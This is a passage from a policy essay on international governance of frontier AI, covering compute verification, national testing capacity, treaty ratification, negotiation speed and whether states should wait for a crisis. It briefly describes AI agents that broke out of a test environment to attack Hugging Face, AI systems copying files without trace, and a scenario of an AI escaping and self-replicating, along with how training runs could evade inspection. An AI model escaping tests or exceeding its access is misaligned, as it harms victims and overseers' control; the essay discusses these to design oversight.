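Chips and buildings are the easiest to check. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so sales records are a good starting point for counting them. Large data centres need power lines and cooling equipment that are visible from space. A chip can also help prove where it is by answering a coded message from a server. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal can cover a longer round trip in that time. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

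How much this helps depends on the size of the training run that states want to catch. The following table assumes that the developer has 100 days and that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, does useful work 40 per cent of the time, and needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

| Training run | Chips needed | Electricity needed |
|---|---|---|
| **10²⁴ operations** | About 300 | 0.4 megawatts |
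| **10²⁵ operations** | About 3,000 | 4 megawatts |
| **10²⁷ operations** | About 300,000 | 400 megawatts |

The run in the last row would be very hard to hide, but three hundred chips would fit in an ordinary office building, and newer chips would need even less space. MacAskill's threshold of 10²⁷ is therefore much easier to police from outside than the 10²⁴ in MIRI's draft treaty. Enforcing a strict limit on small runs would require a nearly complete record of where the world's AI chips are, including those sold before the treaty.

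Inspectors who find a data centre still need a way to check what its chips are computing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save snapshots of a model during training. An inspector would randomly choose some of the stretches between snapshots, repeat the calculations, and see whether they produced the next snapshot. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the stretches, an inspector who checked 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). But this only confirms that the declared run is genuine, and the developer could still be training something else on chips the inspector does not know about.

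In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. They think states could eventually use these methods to verify rules on large-scale AI, but many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

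Changes in how companies build AI make inspection harder. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from those that succeed. Much of the computing goes to running the model, which is also what a data centre does when it serves customers. An inspector who sees only the electricity use may not be able to tell whether the data centre is training a model or serving customers.

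The Hugging Face attack would have been difficult to catch with any method based on counting chips, because about 1,200 agents can run on a small part of a large data centre. An inspector would have needed to read OpenAI's settings and talk to its engineers to learn how the company had isolated its test environment. Embedded evaluators could do this now if companies let them, but people in other countries would have to decide whether to believe the evaluators.

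A duty to warn is easier to check than a ban on unsafe tests, because victims sometimes notice an attack before the company responsible does, as Hugging Face did. If a warning arrives late, the victim can compare the dates. Nobody can make that comparison if an AI system copies files without leaving a trace.

Leicht thinks the political obstacle is worse than the technical one. Researchers have made progress on verification methods, but governments may not trust them "in a highly paranoid international environment". American and Chinese officials increasingly regard their best models as strategic assets. They may refuse to disclose even how much computing power was used to train one, however well the verification equipment works.

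### How many countries can test a frontier model?

The step-by-step approach depends more on national capacity, because national institutes would do most of the work. A charter body could employ its own testers and serve countries that have none, though it would recruit from the same small pool of experts.

The international network of institutes began in November 2024 with the EU and nine countries as members, less than 5 per cent of the UN's 193 member states. Counting every EU country brings the total to 35, but most EU countries could not test a frontier model without the Commission's help. A member institute may also lack the staff, computers and model access needed for testing.

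Only some governments can compel a company to cooperate. The European Commission can do so under the AI Act. China has required companies to submit many public AI services for security assessments since 2023, but officials have focused heavily on political content, which does little to show whether a model can escape from a test. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets officials investigate suspected violations. The British and American institutes still need companies' consent, so the United States, which has most of the frontier companies, has much less power to test their models than it could have.

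Private auditors may do some of this work in the United States. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and that an independent committee to judge their compliance is due to meet by 31 January 2027. This will probably produce useful evidence about the companies' controls. But the auditors will work for the companies, and foreign governments will have no right to their findings.

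An effective system would need strong testing institutes in the few places that host frontier companies, plus enough others to check their results, rather than one in each of the 193 UN member states. Countries without such companies need different skills, such as searching a port's computers after a warning or knowing what to ask the American authorities. Many lack the money even to attend the discussions. Zambia abstained in the Second Committee because nobody had secured the resources for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Global Dialogue, according to EconoTimes.

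### Who has to approve an agreement at home?

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so if all 100 vote, 34 can defeat it. In December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for the UN disability rights convention, five short of the 66 votes it needed. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26 in 1997, with the American chemical industry lobbying for it. A charter for frontier AI would need similar support from both parties, and probably from some of the AI companies.

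Some routes are easier than a treaty that needs Senate approval. Congress can approve an international agreement by passing an ordinary law, as it did in 1994 for the agreement establishing the World Trade Organization. The president can make some agreements alone, or sign a political commitment with no legal force. National institutes can exchange information under a memorandum between officials.

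These options give the step-by-step approach a large advantage, but they cover only its lower steps. A president cannot use a memorandum to let a foreign inspector enter a private laboratory against its owner's wishes. For chemical weapons inspections, Congress had to pass a separate law in 1998 that lets officials seek a warrant if a company refuses. A federal duty to report AI incidents would also need legislation. The Senate's two-thirds rule is therefore only one of the domestic obstacles, and a gradual approach would face the others within a few years.

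California's role in regulating frontier AI complicates this further, because the US Constitution forbids states from making treaties, and they may need Congress's permission for other binding agreements with foreign governments. Californian officials could sign a memorandum with Kenya on sharing what companies report, if state law allowed such sharing, but it would not be binding.

Other governments face fewer hurdles. The British government normally has to put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can delay ratification by objecting. The EU would usually need the European Parliament's consent for such an agreement. China's legislature took less than four months to approve the charter of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

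An agreement that one president can sign alone is also easy for the next to abandon. In 2018 Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran, which Barack Obama had never sent to the Senate as a treaty. But Senate approval offers limited protection. In 2019 Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles without asking the Senate, which had approved it by 93 votes to 5. Foreign governments therefore could not rely on a charter to bind the United States for decades, even if 67 senators had voted for it.

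### Can negotiators keep up?

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do them. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three months since 2024. Later estimates, including one from Britain's AI Security Institute, are closer to four months. A length that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in t months.

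| Negotiation | Duration | Growth if tasks double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UN Charter**, from first draft to entry into force | 14 months | 4 times | 11 times |
| **Council of Europe AI convention**, talks only | About 24 months | 11 times | 64 times |
| **Chemical Weapons Convention**, from signature to entry into force | 51 months | About 160 times | About 7,000 times |

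If the best model can handle a 16-hour task when a two-year negotiation begins, then on the faster trend the best model at the end could handle a task of about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work. Definitions that negotiators had written around the first model would then be applied to a very different one.

The largest figures in the table are too uncertain to take literally. The trend may not continue for four years, and METR already considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few long tasks. A model that can finish longer tasks is also not necessarily more dangerous. Still, even the slower rate is fast compared with the usual pace of diplomacy.

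Forecasts differ so much that they support opposite conclusions about how much time is left. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. A charter that took from January 2027 to January 2029 would come just too late on Clark's forecast but two decades early on the experts', although the two forecasts concern different events and Clark's company sells AI.

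The charter-first approach takes longer to provide any protection, whereas a reporting scheme among willing states could start within months. That scheme would then have to gain stronger powers, which took between 11 and 55 years for the earlier bodies that succeeded. If Clark is right, even a body that matched the fastest of them would still be collecting reports when it needed to carry out inspections.

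### Should states wait for a crisis?

Leicht argues that states will not create meaningful institutions for AI before a crisis, however well designed those institutions are. He thinks researchers are wrong to assume that the right combination of clauses would satisfy everyone, because the leading AI powers do not want what the others could offer.

His second reason is that governments disagree about how important AI will be. At the start of 2025, the United States announced a plan to divide the world into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. The plan put India in the middle tier and split the EU between tiers. He argues that these governments would have bargained hard over their places if they had understood how much AI mattered, and he takes their weak reaction as a sign that their diplomats did not.

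Governments also change their minds during negotiations. The EU AI Act began as a technical law about product safety. When AI became a major political issue, ministers and heads of government took over from the technical advisers. They had different priorities and little reason to trust earlier compromises, and the law almost failed. A worldwide treaty could go through several such shifts, and delegates would have to start again after each one. Talks that began with deepfakes and copyright might end with cyberwarfare.

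Leicht therefore expects narrow agreements that respond to particular events, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack or an arms race that has become too expensive. One of his examples is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships once Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States no longer needed to. His preferred model is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country and had American, Russian and Chinese support.

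Events since he wrote the essay both support and weaken his case. He wrote that middle-power governments cared and knew less about AI than those they hoped to constrain. More than twenty leaders have since signed the Call for Control, so the claim that they care less is now much less true. But they signed after AI agents had broken into real systems, as he would have predicted. The United States and China responded to the events of the same period with a warning channel, which is the sort of narrow deal he had in mind.

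One objection is that a crisis leaves no time to design an institution. If an AI system escaped and began copying itself, diplomats would first have to decide who could declare an emergency, who could enter a data centre and whose tests to trust. Leicht largely accepts this, admitting that his scenarios leave little time to create new institutions. He also warns that rushed settlements can be terrible, citing the Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators ignored their experts under pressure to punish Germany.

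His own best example also supports the opposite view. Iran's secret nuclear sites became public in 2002, so governments had thirteen years before the 2015 deal, including some twenty months of intensive talks at the end. They also did not need to invent a way to check compliance, because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency already knew Iran's facilities and had decades of experience. As after the discovery in Iraq, a working body already existed, and without it the narrow deal would have been far harder to verify.

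Leicht wants experts to prepare short proposals in advance and keep them "in the drawer", so that exhausted leaders at a 2 a.m. meeting can adopt one part without accepting the rest. He also wants countries such as Switzerland, Germany, Qatar and India to learn more about AI, since they may have to mediate. Defenders of a charter could accept most of this and start drafting now, writing clauses that work separately. A warning duty, for example, should still make sense if the leaders reject the inspection clause. But drafting does not provide trained inspectors, secure computers or a list of people to call. Someone has to pay for those before the emergency, and a small reporting body would be a cheap way to start.

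### The conditions in December 2026

The table separates the beginning of the step-by-step approach from its later stages because sharing reports requires very different conditions from inspecting companies or punishing states.

| Condition | Step-by-step, to begin | Step-by-step, to gain strong powers | Charter-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Great-power consent** | **Partly met.** The United States and China have agreed to warn each other, but not other countries | **Unmet.** Neither has accepted foreign inspection of its companies | **Unmet.** Washington rejects any global authority, and Beijing's support for the UN has not included inspections |
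| **Verification** | **Partly met.** Victims can expose some late warnings, but nobody can confirm that companies report everything | **Partly met.** Large data centres are visible, while test environments are hard to check without companies' cooperation | **Partly met.** States could detect the largest training runs, but not smaller runs or most unsafe tests |
| **National capacity** | **Partly met.** A few institutes can test frontier models, mostly with companies' consent | **Unmet.** The American and British institutes cannot compel access | **Partly met.** The body could hire its own testers, but few people have the skills |
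| **Domestic law** | **Met.** Officials can share much of what they already know under memoranda | **Unmet.** The United States has no federal law that requires incident reports or admits inspectors | **Unmet.** A treaty needs two-thirds of the US Senate, and inspections need a further law |
| **Time** | **Met.** A pilot could start within months | **Unmet.** Earlier bodies took at least 11 years | **Partly met.** Two years of talks would fit the slow forecasts but not the fast ones |
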